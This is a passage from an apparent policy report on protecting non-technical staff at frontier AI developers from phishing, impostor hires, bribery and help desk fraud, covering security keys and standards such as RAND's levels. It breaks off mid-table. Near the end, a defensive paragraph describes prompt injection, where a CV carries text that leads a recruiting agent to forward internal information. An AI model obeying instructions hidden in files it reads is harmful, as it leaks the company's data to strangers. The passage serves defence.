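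Criminals also try to bribe staff, some of whom refuse. In 2025 a ransomware gang offered Joe Tidy, a BBC journalist, a share of any ransom in return for access to the BBC's systems through his laptop. Tidy reported the offer and later wrote about it. In 2020 a Tesla employee in Nevada turned down $1 million to install malware and told the company, and the FBI arrested the man who had made the offer. As with phishing, nobody counts the refusals, so it is impossible to tell how often bribes succeed with either support agents or engineers.

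### Planted: applicants with false identities

North Korea sends people to work remotely for foreign companies under other people's names, mainly to earn money for the state. A UN panel of experts estimated in 2024 that the scheme brought in $250 million to $600 million a year. The worker usually connects from another country to a company laptop that an accomplice keeps running in the United States. One accomplice, Christina Chapman of Arizona, helped workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025.

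KnowBe4, a security company that sells anti-phishing training, reported in July 2024 that it had hired one of these workers as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant passed four video interviews. The background check found nothing wrong because the identity belonged to a real American. The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. When the work laptop arrived, it began loading malware, and KnowBe4's security team isolated it within about half an hour. The company said it lost no data. It gives new employees little access at first, which would have limited the damage if the team had been slower.

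In a case the US Justice Department announced in June 2025, workers had used the identities of more than 80 people to get jobs at more than 100 American companies. One employer was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. An overseas accomplice accessed its files, including export-controlled technical data.

Estimates of the scale count different things:

- The security company CrowdStrike said in August 2025 that it had found such workers at more than 320 companies in twelve months, over three times as many as the year before.
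- Okta linked about 130 false identities to more than 6,500 job interviews at some 5,000 companies up to mid-2025, and saw growing interest in companies that specialise in AI.
- Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024, and that they increasingly sought AI and machine learning jobs.

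CrowdStrike and Okta sell products that address the problem, but Amazon's figure comes from its own hiring. None of these figures shows how many impostors reached a frontier developer. They are also likely out of date, because AI has made the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers, including some who could not otherwise write basic code, were using Claude to prepare for interviews and then to do the work.

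Recruiters and HR officers are the main barrier to impostor applicants, since they decide whether the person in a video interview is the person described on the CV. The jobs these applicants seek are nearly always technical, so, as with a help desk reset, the intruder gains an engineer's access by deceiving someone in a non-technical role.

Recruiters can be good at spotting planted applicants. At the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken in 2025, an applicant for an engineering job joined the first call under a different name from the one on the CV, and the voice occasionally changed. One of the applicant's email addresses was on a list that other companies had shared. Kraken continued the process to learn more, and in the last interview asked the applicant to hold up an identity document and name some local restaurants. The applicant could not answer convincingly.

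Screening is also more efficient before hiring than after, because impostors are far more common among applicants than thieves are among employees. If 1% of applicants for a remote engineering job were impostors, and a check had the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate as before, about one in six or seven of the people it flagged would be an impostor. For an honest applicant, a false alarm means little more than an extra meeting. Meeting applicants in person, or having them collect the laptop in person with an identity document, would defeat most versions of this scheme. It would not stop a real researcher who applied under their own name but had already been recruited by an intelligence service. *AI Security Priorities* lists vetting people for access to sensitive AI capabilities as an area for work.

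### Engineers who took AI secrets

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee involved a software engineer, not office staff. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The files described Google's custom AI chips, the systems built from them and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models, but did not include model weights.

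At the same time, Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer at one Chinese start-up. Ding then founded another, Zhisuan, and told investors it could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google could have discovered this earlier. According to the 2024 indictment, it noticed in December 2023 that Ding had uploaded files from China. Ding told an investigator that they were a record of past work and signed a statement promising not to keep any. Google searched its logs and found the much larger earlier copying only after Ding had resigned and it had learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. The indictment also alleges that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office door to make it seem that he was at work in the United States. An HR officer or receptionist who compared travel, badge and leave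 records might have noticed the discrepancy.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria upheld the trade secret convictions but described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

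On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Ding was also fined $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), or $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities linked to the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)).

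If the theft really was feeble, the case is still worrying because a disorganised engineer kept copying for about a year before anyone noticed. It also fits CERT's description of theft for business advantage, in which a technical employee with ordinary access already has a competing company under way and resigns soon after the theft. But most of the copying took place long before this engineer resigned, so a check on departing staff would have come too late to prevent it.

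Other cases also involve engineers. Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, received an 18-month sentence in 2020 and was later given a presidential pardon. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly copying confidential material about Grok before moving to OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI too, alleging among other things that a senior finance executive had taken knowledge of how xAI builds data centres so quickly. If that is true, a finance job can give someone access to secrets a competitor wants without any access to code. These are xAI's claims about a rival, not court findings.

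### HR as a target and a source of warnings

HR officers see many of the events that precede insider crimes. The stressors that CERT's latest guide records most often are termination (375 incidents), resignation (245), a change of position within the company (55) and a merger or acquisition (43). HR handles the paperwork for all four, often before the employee's colleagues know. Supervisors are more likely to notice changes in behaviour, and the security team can see unusual downloads. What each of them sees may look innocent on its own, which is why CERT wants HR, legal and security staff to work together on insider risk.

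The timing of HR's actions can matter more than any prediction. In a case CERT described in 2012, a mortgage company told a contract programmer that the contract was ending but let the programmer finish the day. In that time, the programmer planted code designed to wipe 4,000 servers three months later. Another engineer found it by chance five days after the programmer left. The company could have prevented this by closing the programmer's account before giving the news, which requires HR to tell IT first.

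A contract systems administrator at a government agency planted code to delete the agency's files. The administrator had concealed being fired from a previous job for misusing computers, which CERT suggests a background check by the contracting firm might have uncovered.

The same records make HR a target. Someone who reads an HR officer's email can learn who has resigned, who is in dispute with a manager and who has asked for an advance on their salary. These details would help an outsider choose whom to bribe, as would the salaries and job offers that Cathedral's agents saw at Anthropic. The outsider could also use the HR officer's account to approve a false applicant. Companies can reduce both risks by restricting who can open personnel files, recording each time someone does and requiring a second person to confirm a new hire's identity.

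HR should share only some of what it knows with the security team. EU data protection law limits how companies can reuse information they collected for another purpose, and CERT notes that this can restrict the use of HR data in insider monitoring. Employees may also stop telling HR about debts or illness if they expect the security team to hear of it, and HR would then lose the chance to help. CERT's 2018 guide reports a survey in which organisations that gave their employees more support had less insider misbehaviour. This is only a correlation, and a troubled workplace could produce both unsupportive managers and misconduct. Still, offering help to employees in financial trouble does no harm to the many who would never have stolen anything.

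## Controls tested on real staff: sign-in, help desks, untrusted files and separation

Helping troubled employees and closing accounts on time protect against insiders. Companies rely on other controls to stop outsiders from using an honest employee's access, and they have tested these controls very unevenly. Google has published records on tens of thousands of employees who sign in with security keys. The evidence for calling employees back before resetting their logins, or for opening strangers' files in isolation, comes mostly from individual intrusions and expert judgement. In randomised trials, awareness training made little difference.

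### Why a security key does not work on a fake site

A login code works for whoever types it in first, so a fake login page can collect it along with the password.

With a security key there is no code to give away. Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, in *Security Keys*, describe the design, which Google helped to develop. When the recruiter registers a key with a website, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for that site alone. The website stores the public number, and the private one stays with the recruiter's key. Each later sign-in then has four steps:

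1. The website sends the recruiter's browser a random value, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes a scrambled form of the challenge to the key, together with the web address it is connected to.
3. The key checks whether it has a private number for that address. If it does, and the recruiter touches it, it uses the private number to sign the challenge.
4. The website checks the signature against the public number it stored.

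The third step fails on a fake site, even if the recruiter believes the site is real. The attacker can fetch a genuine challenge from the real site and pass it on, but the recruiter's browser gives the key the fake site's address, and the key has no private number for that address. Lang and colleagues designed the system assuming that most people would fall for a skilled imitation. Passkeys use the same check, with a phone or computer in place of the separate key.

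### Google's employees

Lang and colleagues describe how Google moved more than 50,000 employees from one-time codes to security keys over about two years. In the period they studied, 3% of sign-ins with codes failed and none with keys did. Signing in was also faster, partly because most employees had a tiny key that stayed in the computer and only needed a touch. Keys consistently led to fewer support requests than codes, and Google's support staff estimated that the change saved them thousands of hours a year. Google spent more on hardware, because it bought one key for each computer, or about two per employee.

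Lang and colleagues gave no figure for the gain in security, which they called hard to quantify because it consists of attacks that failed. Later, in July 2018, a Google spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity (2018), Brian Krebs' news site, that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" since early 2017, when the company made keys compulsory for its more than 85,000 employees.

Google did not say how many takeovers it had suffered before, and any that went unnoticed would be missing from its record. Still, careful employees are unlikely to explain a year and a half without a known takeover. In the university study of messages from colleagues, 5.1% of staff entered data after a single phishing email. At that rate, one such email to everyone at Google would have collected more than 4,000 passwords.

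### Keys compared with codes and prompts

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues compared security keys with other kinds of extra proof in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019). They examined more than 350,000 attempts to hijack consumer Google accounts in early 2018 in which Google had asked for something besides the password.

| Extra proof | Bulk phishing attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped |
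|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | Both of two |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 94% | Too few to measure |
| Naming the phone number on the account | 26% | 50% |
| Naming the place of the last login | 10% | Too few to measure |

The 100% for keys has a margin of error of 28 percentage points, which implies only about a dozen attempts. A prompt that stops 99% of attempts would have about an 89% chance of stopping all of a dozen. The study therefore cannot show that keys work better than prompts against bulk phishing. The argument for keys depends on how they work, because a key gives users nothing comparable to a code or prompt that they could be talked into sharing or approving. Codes and prompts did noticeably worse against attackers who chose their victims, probably because such attackers have time to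 persuade someone.

In the earlier example of 500 employees who are each fooled 2% of the time, the attacker has about a 91% chance of getting into at least one account if text-message codes stop 76% of the attempts that follow. The chance falls to 63% with prompts that stop 90%, and to about 10% with a control that stops 99%. The true chances for codes and prompts are probably higher today, since criminals can now rent tools that get past both.

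### Twilio and Cloudflare

In mid-July 2022, attackers sent hundreds of text messages to current and former employees of Twilio, whose software sends calls and texts for other businesses. The messages appeared to come from the IT department and linked to copies of Twilio's login page. Some employees entered their credentials, which the attackers used to open internal administrative tools. The attackers reached the accounts of 209 customers and of 93 users of Authy, Twilio's own app for login codes, according to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022).

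Cloudflare, an internet security and infrastructure company, faced a very similar attack on 20 July. Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) reports that at least 76 employees received phishing texts in under a minute. Three entered their passwords on the fake page, which immediately relayed them to the attackers and could have relayed a one-time code too. The attackers tried the passwords on the real login page but couldn't get in, because every application required a hardware key. Cloudflare had used only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021.

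The two cases form an imperfect natural experiment, because the companies also differed in how fast they reacted. Cloudflare's employees reported the texts almost immediately, and within ten minutes the company had blocked the fake site and warned everyone. Twilio learned of the intrusion on 4 August, weeks after the messages went out. Cloudflare's logs are more direct evidence that the security keys worked, because they recorded the attackers entering correct passwords and then failing at the key. Speed alone might not have been enough, since Cloudflare reset the stolen passwords about 48 minutes after the first texts, and an attacker with a working code could have signed in before then.

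Cloudflare advertised its own products in its account of the attack, and Google helped create the standard for keys, so both had reasons to praise keys. Twilio had less reason to, but it responded to the breach by giving keys to all its employees.

After collecting the login details, the fake page also downloaded software for controlling the victim's computer remotely, a step that a key would not have stopped. None of Cloudflare's employees got that far, and the company believes its protection on their devices would have blocked the installation.

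### What gets round a key

A key protects the sign-in itself. The website then gives the browser a session token, which proves that the person has signed in. Anyone who copies the token can act as that person until it expires. Malware on a laptop can copy it, but the Hacktron researchers took over OpenAI employees' sessions without malware. Companies can shorten sessions, as Twilio did after its breach, or make tokens work only on the devices they manage. Shorter sessions mean more frequent sign-ins, but each one takes only a few seconds if the employee's key stays in the computer.

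An employee can also sign in correctly and then approve an intruder's application, as in the UNC6040 campaign. The approval page is genuine, so a security key works as intended, and the application gets its own token. Attackers can also abuse the sign-in method meant for televisions and other devices without a proper keyboard. An employee who enters a short code on a genuine page then signs in the attacker's device. Companies can let only administrators approve applications, and can switch off this sign-in method for staff who don't need it.

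The remaining way in is to replace the key or avoid it. A caller may persuade the help desk to register a new one, or an intruder may find that the company still accepts text-message codes as a fallback. Google's consumer login system prevents the second problem by never offering a weaker check to someone who has failed a stronger one.

How common these methods are depends on whether one counts attempts or successes. SOCRadar, a security company, cites Microsoft data from early 2025 in which more than 97% of attacks on logins were password guessing. Stolen tokens, fake sites that relay logins, deceptive approvals and attacks on the login system itself together made up less than 3%. Microsoft (2025) also reports that multi-factor login blocks over 99% of unauthorised access attempts, but that figure gives little reassurance about targeted attacks. If 97 of every 100 attempts are password guesses,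 a second factor could stop all of them, let through one of the other three attempts and still block 99%.

The same methods are common in successful intrusions. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly summary from Cisco's incident response team, found authentication abuse in 65% of its cases, up from 35% in the previous quarter. The category covers relayed logins, stolen tokens, repeated prompts, devices that attackers registered themselves, and old sign-in methods that skip the second check. Security keys would have prevented some of these, so the share of cases that show a way round them is well below 65%.

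Talos' figures also vary a lot between quarters. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q3 2025* (2025) reports that software flaws rose from under 10% of its cases to over 60% in a single quarter of 2025, largely because of one campaign. A rise from 35% to 65% may therefore reflect a few busy groups.

Evidence on the individual methods is thinner:

- **Stolen tokens.** Mandiant found that attackers in 2025 collected long-lived tokens and session cookies, some of them from suppliers, and used these to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers.
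- **Device codes.** Microsoft (2026) saw only early signs of this method in the first quarter of the year. In the second quarter, Talos saw it in phishing cases and found a platform that offered it to criminals as a service.
- **Help desk resets.** Mandiant's 11% for voice phishing includes calls to help desks but does not separate them. Microsoft also saw a surge in calls to help desks from criminals asking for passwords, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*.

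Logins also matter in intrusions that begin another way. Descope, which sells login software, notes that 39% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 data involved credential abuse at some point.

### Help desk resets

Once employees sign in with keys, persuading the help desk to replace one becomes more attractive to an intruder. Many desks identify callers by asking questions, which the consumer study suggests is a poor check. Phishers correctly answered the question about the account's phone number about three-quarters of the time, and the one about the last login place nine times in ten. Account owners also struggled with the questions that phishers found harder. Only 22% of people trying to recover an account passed their security question, and 13% gave the date they had opened it. Unlike an online form, an agent on the phone can notice hesitation, but the impostors at Marks and Spencer and in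 Unit 42's cases had prepared their answers.

Texting a code to the employee's phone is better, but the real employee may give it away. Doerfler and colleagues cite an experiment in which Siadati and colleagues got half the participants to hand over such a code. When the text message carried a clearer warning, only 8% did. A help desk that uses codes should therefore say in the message what the code is for and that nobody will ask for it.

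In a call-back, the help-desk agent hangs up and dials the number already on file. This defeats a caller who has only a cloned voice and some personal details. It fails if the intruder was able to change that number first, so employees should not be able to edit their own entry without a second check. Krebs notes that criminals also sometimes persuade phone companies to transfer a victim's number to them.

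Manager confirmation means that the help-desk agent contacts the employee's manager through the staff directory and asks whether the request is genuine. An impostor then has to deceive both the agent and the manager, or control one of their accounts. The closest measured equivalent is a code sent to a backup email address, which stopped 92% of bulk phishing attempts in Google's data. Doerfler and colleagues think some of the attackers who got through already controlled the backup account. An impostor may likewise control the second channel here, so the agent should not accept as proof a chat message from the manager, or the word of a "manager" whom the caller brings into the conversation.

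Checking identity documents in person rules out anyone unwilling to turn up, but it is the most expensive check, especially for remote staff. A video call is a weaker substitute because fraudsters can fake one, as they did at Arup.

The extra work looks manageable if the help desk uses the strictest checks only where they matter most. If each of 5,300 employees needs a reset every two years, the desk would handle 2,650 resets a year. An extra 15 minutes for each would take about 660 hours, roughly a third of one full-time job. RAND's suggested limits for SL3 would let at most 170 people work with the weights in some way. At the same rate, they would need about 85 resets a year, few enough to do in person.

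Giving each employee two keys reduces the load further, because someone who loses one can use the other to register a replacement without calling the help desk. Genuine reset requests from people who have lost both keys then become rare, which should make agents more suspicious of them. The main gap is that an agent may skip the check, as Clorox says happened in 2023. Software that blocks a reset until the agent records the call-back is more reliable than a written procedure, though an agent could still enter a false record.

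A company can also restrict a newly reset login for a day. It can notify the manager as well as the employee, because an intruder may delete the employee's warning email. Talos recommends help desk verification before anyone registers a new sign-in device, but this gives the desk more requests to judge. Mandiant's Jurgen Kutscher told CyberScoop that calling a help desk takes an attacker more time and skill than using email. Each additional check therefore probably deters some callers.

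These arguments come from intrusions where a check was missing or a help-desk agent ignored it, so the evidence is weaker than it is for security keys. A developer could get better evidence cheaply by hiring people to call its own help desk and recording how many get a reset under each procedure.

### Strangers' files

Recruiters, accounts clerks and support agents can't refuse files from strangers, so the safest approach is to assume that some are malicious. Isolation opens each file on a separate, disposable machine and shows the employee only a picture of its contents. Any harmful code then runs on a machine with no logins and no connection to the office network. This might have contained the malicious spreadsheet sent to RSA employees in 2011.

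After the 2022 attack, Cloudflare decided to apply a similar approach to websites. It now restricts or isolates sites whose addresses are less than a day old, and isolates unfamiliar sites with words such as "okta" or "sso" in their names. The attackers had registered their fake address less than 40 minutes before sending the first text, too recently for Cloudflare's automatic detection to catch it. The age rule would have covered that address, but an attacker could get around the rule by waiting a day before using a new one. Cloudflare did not report how often isolation has stopped an attack.

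An isolated page can still collect a typed password unless the company also blocks typing, and a document can direct an employee to another device. Talos describes a phishing campaign, mainly against Australian organisations, that sent PDFs containing QR codes. An employee who scans one with a phone opens a fake login page that the work computer's protections don't cover. A security key would still stop the attacker from using the password.

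Recruiters also receive files through LinkedIn and personal email, as in the Screening Serpens case. They would receive fewer this way if the developer asked candidates to upload their documents to an application site that converts them into plain, harmless copies. The converter needs isolation too, because it handles every stranger's file. In the Hacktron case, the flaw in OpenAI's forum was in a component that processed uploaded images.

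Isolated viewers are most inconvenient for the people who open the most files. A designer's interactive portfolio or a spreadsheet with working formulas may not display properly in one. If recruiters regularly need the original files, the company should give them a separate computer for opening them rather than allow an exception on their normal one.

### Payments

A security key confirms who is signing in but not what they are approving. Lang and colleagues note that a key has no display, so an attacker who controls the computer could change the amount of a transfer without the employee knowing. Most payment fraud does not require this, because the clerk makes the payment willingly. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million fraudulent emails posing as business contacts in the first quarter of 2026, mostly generic, low-effort messages.

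The standard control requires two people for each payment or change of bank details, one to enter it and one to approve it. How much this helps depends on whether the approver checks the request independently. If a false story fools 5% of clerks and 5% of approvers, and the two judge independently, it fools both once in 400 attempts on average. If the approver relies on the clerk's word, the rate stays close to 5%.

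The approver should therefore call the supplier or executive on a number the company already had, not one from the request. At Arup, a limit on the daily total might also have stopped some of the 15 transfers. Two-person approval also makes fraud harder for insiders such as the payroll manager who added her husband to the payroll. The drawback is delay, especially on urgent payments, which are also the kind fraudsters most often invent. For a developer worried about its models, payment controls matter less than the other controls because they do little to stop someone from reaching the weights.

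### Limiting what an account can reach

Some accounts will be compromised even with security keys and careful help desks. After its breach, Twilio removed or limited functions in the administrative tools that the intruders had used. Coinbase limited what its support agents could do, so criminals who bribed them could not move customers' money. Both cases suggest removing employees' access to actions they rarely need, especially actions that affect many customers or other employees' logins.

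Segmentation limits the damage from intrusions that deceive nobody, such as Cathedral's into Anthropic's business systems. A limit on outgoing email makes it harder to deceive many colleagues from a hijacked account. Talos found that the lack of such limits helped intruders spread in almost 15% of its cases. In one case, the intruders sent more than 6,600 messages shortly after taking over a mailbox. A limit of a few hundred messages a day would hardly affect a recruiter's work, but it would not hinder an attacker who needs to write to only one engineer.

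Outside applications need their own limits because each one can hold a token that keeps working whether or not anyone signs in. Mandiant recommends auditing these applications regularly and requiring all of them to use the company's central login system. Microsoft (2025) observed attackers turning to the accounts that applications and scripts use, because these often have broad permissions and weak protection.

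AI agents that act for staff raise the same problem. An agent cannot touch a security key, so it works with a token issued after its user signs in, and anyone who can direct the agent can use that token. In its *Digital Defense Report* (2026), Microsoft counts agents among the identities that companies must control, along with employees and applications. An agent should have its own account with fewer permissions than its user has, and that account should expire when the task ends.

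AI agents used in recruiting need particular care because a CV can contain text that an agent follows as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. If the agent that reads CVs can also search the recruiter's chat and send messages, a stranger's file could make it forward internal information. It is safer to have one agent read strangers' files with no access to anything else, and to have a person approve whatever leaves the company. Security keys can help with the approval, because a system can require a new touch of the key before a sensitive action. This advice is based on how agents work and has been tested less in practice than the advice on sign-in.

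Companies also need to keep logs long enough to show what an intruder reached. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, but the median for espionage and for North Korean IT workers was 122 days. A developer that deletes its logs after 90 days would have lost the start of more than half of the cases in those two groups. Talos found insufficient logging in 42% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, and in several of them investigators could not establish how the intruder got in or what was taken because of the gaps.

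### Friction and workarounds

Strict controls can drive people to workarounds that are less safe than what the controls replaced. A recruiter who cannot open a portfolio at work may open it on a personal laptop, and a help-desk agent facing a long queue may skip the call-back.

Google's consumer data show that a second factor can make signing in harder. People with two-factor login completed only 67% of sign-ins that asked for a security key. In a separate experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when the login system asked for it (Google, 2019). Among two-factor users who failed a first attempt, 98.4% succeeded within a week, a slightly higher rate than for people who used only a password, but a week is too long for an accounts clerk to wait.

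Google's employees had far less trouble with the same technology because their keys were already in their computers and the company had issued enough of them. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that how much trouble a control causes depends heavily on how a company introduces it. The objection is therefore weak against keys but stronger against isolation, which slows down work that recruiters do all day.

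Companies also create workarounds by adding exceptions to their own email filters. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes malicious messages in the third quarter that imitated familiar business services and showed the risk of these exceptions. A company might add an exception after its filter blocks a genuine invoice or a candidate's CV, so exceptions are likely to build up for the accounts and recruiting mailboxes.

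Unapproved AI tools may be the most common workaround. BriefGlance's *Vulnerability Exploitation Overtakes Stolen Credentials as Top Breach Entry Point* reports Verizon's figure that employee use of them rose from 15% to 45% in a year. This doesn't show that strict rules caused the increase, since employees may simply find the tools useful. An AI developer can address the problem more easily than most companies by giving staff a capable in-house assistant, but that assistant needs the access limits described above.

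Companies also need to hear about workarounds and mistakes. Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees who gave away their passwords, and it encourages staff to report anything suspicious. More than 90% of the reports are false alarms, which take up the security team's time, but in July 2022 staff reports alerted the team within a minute or so of the first phishing texts.

### The controls compared

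| Control | Main roles | What it interrupts | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security keys and passkeys | All | Using a stolen password | Natural experiment (Twilio and Cloudflare) and Google's rollout, which had no control group | Stolen sessions, approvals and resets |
| Short sessions on managed devices | All | Using a stolen session | Cases and expert judgement | Malware on the managed device |
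| Administrator approval for outside applications | All, especially sales and support | Copying data through a connected application | Cases | Breaches at suppliers the company has already approved |
| Call-back, manager confirmation or in-person check | Help desk | Taking over a login through a reset | Cases in which agents made no adequate check | Agents who skip it, and hijacked phone numbers |
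| Opening files in isolation | Recruiting, accounts, support | Gaining a foothold through a malicious file | Cases and expert judgement | Personal devices, and QR codes scanned by phone |
| Second approver who checks independently | Finance | Fraudulent payments | Case (Arup) | Approvers who rely on a colleague's word |
| Least access and segmentation | All | Lateral movement | Cases (Twilio, Coinbase, RSA) and expert judgement | Keys left in documents, and deceived engineers |
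| Narrow permissions for AI agents | All | Fast use of everything an account can open | Expert judgement | Instructions hidden in files that an agent has to read |
| Awareness training | All | The deception itself | Randomised trials, with little or no effect | Convincing messages |

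## What standards, laws and developers' policies require for these roles

Security rules for frontier developers come from voluntary benchmarks, a European code of practice, a Californian law and the companies' own policies. Nearly all of them prioritise protecting model weights. They affect recruiters and accounts clerks mainly through general clauses on training, background checks and access, and several leave out controls that would help these staff most.

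### Office staff in RAND's five levels

RAND offers its benchmarks as a rough guide that no company has to follow. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows the main measures each level adds for employees without access to a model.

| Level | Training | Vetting and insider measures | Accounts and offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic security training for new staff | None | Least access, by a few broad roles such as engineering or HR |
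| SL2 | Regular compulsory training and simulated phishing | None | Email security tools, badge readers, guards and cameras |
| SL3 | How to recognise an approach and report it | Background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to sensitive systems | Software that enforces security rules; suppliers as secure as the developer |
| SL4 | No addition | Insider programme in two tiers, and occasional integrity tests | Bans on phones near the network |
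| SL5 | No addition | Bodyguards or similar protection for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material | Nobody works alone on the isolated systems that hold weights |

Vetting starts at SL3 because RAND leaves insiders out of the first two levels. Screening every six months applies to people with access to the weights "or any sensitive systems". A help desk tool that can reset an engineer's login ought to count as a sensitive system, though RAND does not mention it. At SL4, the insider programme has two tiers. One covers everyone with access to the internal network, which includes nearly all office staff. The other covers only people with direct access to the weights, and follows the US military's scheme for people who work with nuclear weapons.

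RAND recommends that all staff report suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking material, in which colleagues had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Reports can therefore expose some thieves, but in most of the cases studied, colleagues seem to have noticed nothing.

Security keys have the best evidence of any control, but RAND's SL2 does not require them for most office work. It requires a key only for "sensitive interactions", which means dealings with the weights, code that can reach them, or the code and settings that secure the system. A recruiter's email login is none of these, so a developer could meet SL2 while its recruiters still signed in with codes sent by text message. SL3 also requires a developer to reach the "Advanced" stage of the Zero Trust Maturity Model from CISA, a US government agency.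 At that stage, an organisation starts using phishing-resistant sign-in for everyone.

None of RAND's lists includes a procedure for verifying callers who ask for a login reset, or a requirement to open strangers' files in isolation. The nearest measure is the SL3 rule on suppliers, which would cover an outsourced help desk like Clorox's.

At SL3, RAND wants software to enforce security rules wherever possible, for example by disabling links in emails from outside the company. Disabling links would make recruiters' work harder, and an isolated viewer would give much of the same protection without tempting them to use private devices.

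SL3 also includes a test relevant to office accounts, in which an outside team receives an employee's login and examines what an insider could do with it.

### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is working out what RAND's highest security level, SL5, would require in practice. About 100 engineers and security specialists from AI developers, government and data centre companies take part in its technical work. It aims to enable a developer to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

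*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, proposes giving every job one of five sensitivity levels, according to its access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. Most office staff, such as receptionists, would probably fall into the lowest. Even at that level, new employees would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances, which asks about relatives abroad, debts and drug use. They would also sign a non-disclosure agreement, consent to monitoring and be screened again every 18 months.

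Employees' obligations grow with their access. At level three, they report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At level four, they give notice of travel, and the company interviews them and their referees. At level five, which is for people who look after the weights, they are screened again every 13 months and face restrictions that continue after they leave.

Help desk staff are hard to place on this scale. They never touch a model, so they could easily be put on the lowest level, but the login system they work with is surely security-critical infrastructure. A developer that grades jobs by what staff can access directly would grade them too low, because they can give a caller someone else's access.

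Of the draft's rules, those on networks would change office work most. Protected models, including those for internal use, would run on a network with no outside connections, in rooms that only level-five staff may enter without an escort. An intruder could no longer reach such a model by hijacking a recruiter's single sign-on session, but the recruiter could not use it either and would have to use a less capable assistant.

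Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI are listed as contributors to the draft, but this does not mean that either company has adopted it. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can ever be thorough enough for SL5 and think companies may need help from government. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would include personnel security.

### Laws and codes

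The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders.

Several of the Code's measures apply to the whole office, including multi-factor login, restrictions on sharing accounts, and email filters against phishing. The trials found that training changes little, so filters suit the evidence better than more training would. But the Code does not require phishing-resistant sign-in.

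The Code also requires background checks on employees and contractors who could reasonably gain access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control that access. Read literally, this covers help desk agents who can reset an engineer's login, even if they work for an outside supplier. It would not cover most recruiters.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. The law does not prescribe any vetting, training or sign-in method.

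The two regimes also differ on disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the duty would not cover a theft through a hijacked office account that hurt no one. Signatories to the EU Code promise to report a serious breach of this kind to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of it, although the public may not hear about it.

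Government guidance is mostly voluntary. Britain's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, from January 2025, asks organisations to tailor AI security training to each role, which for recruiters could mean learning about instructions hidden in CVs. British security agencies also publish advice for technology start-ups on pre-employment checks. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The agencies may offer these companies help with vetting staff, among other services, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

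### Bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

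These powers concern what a model can do, and would affect office staff only if the regulator also looked at how developers guard their models. The original July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to that. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. An audit could cover help desk procedures, but nothing on that list requires it to.

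### What the developers promise

The three best-known developers describe their protection in different ways, which makes their promises hard to compare.

| Developer and policy | Attackers it should withstand | Outside its scope | Controls described |
|---|---|---|---|
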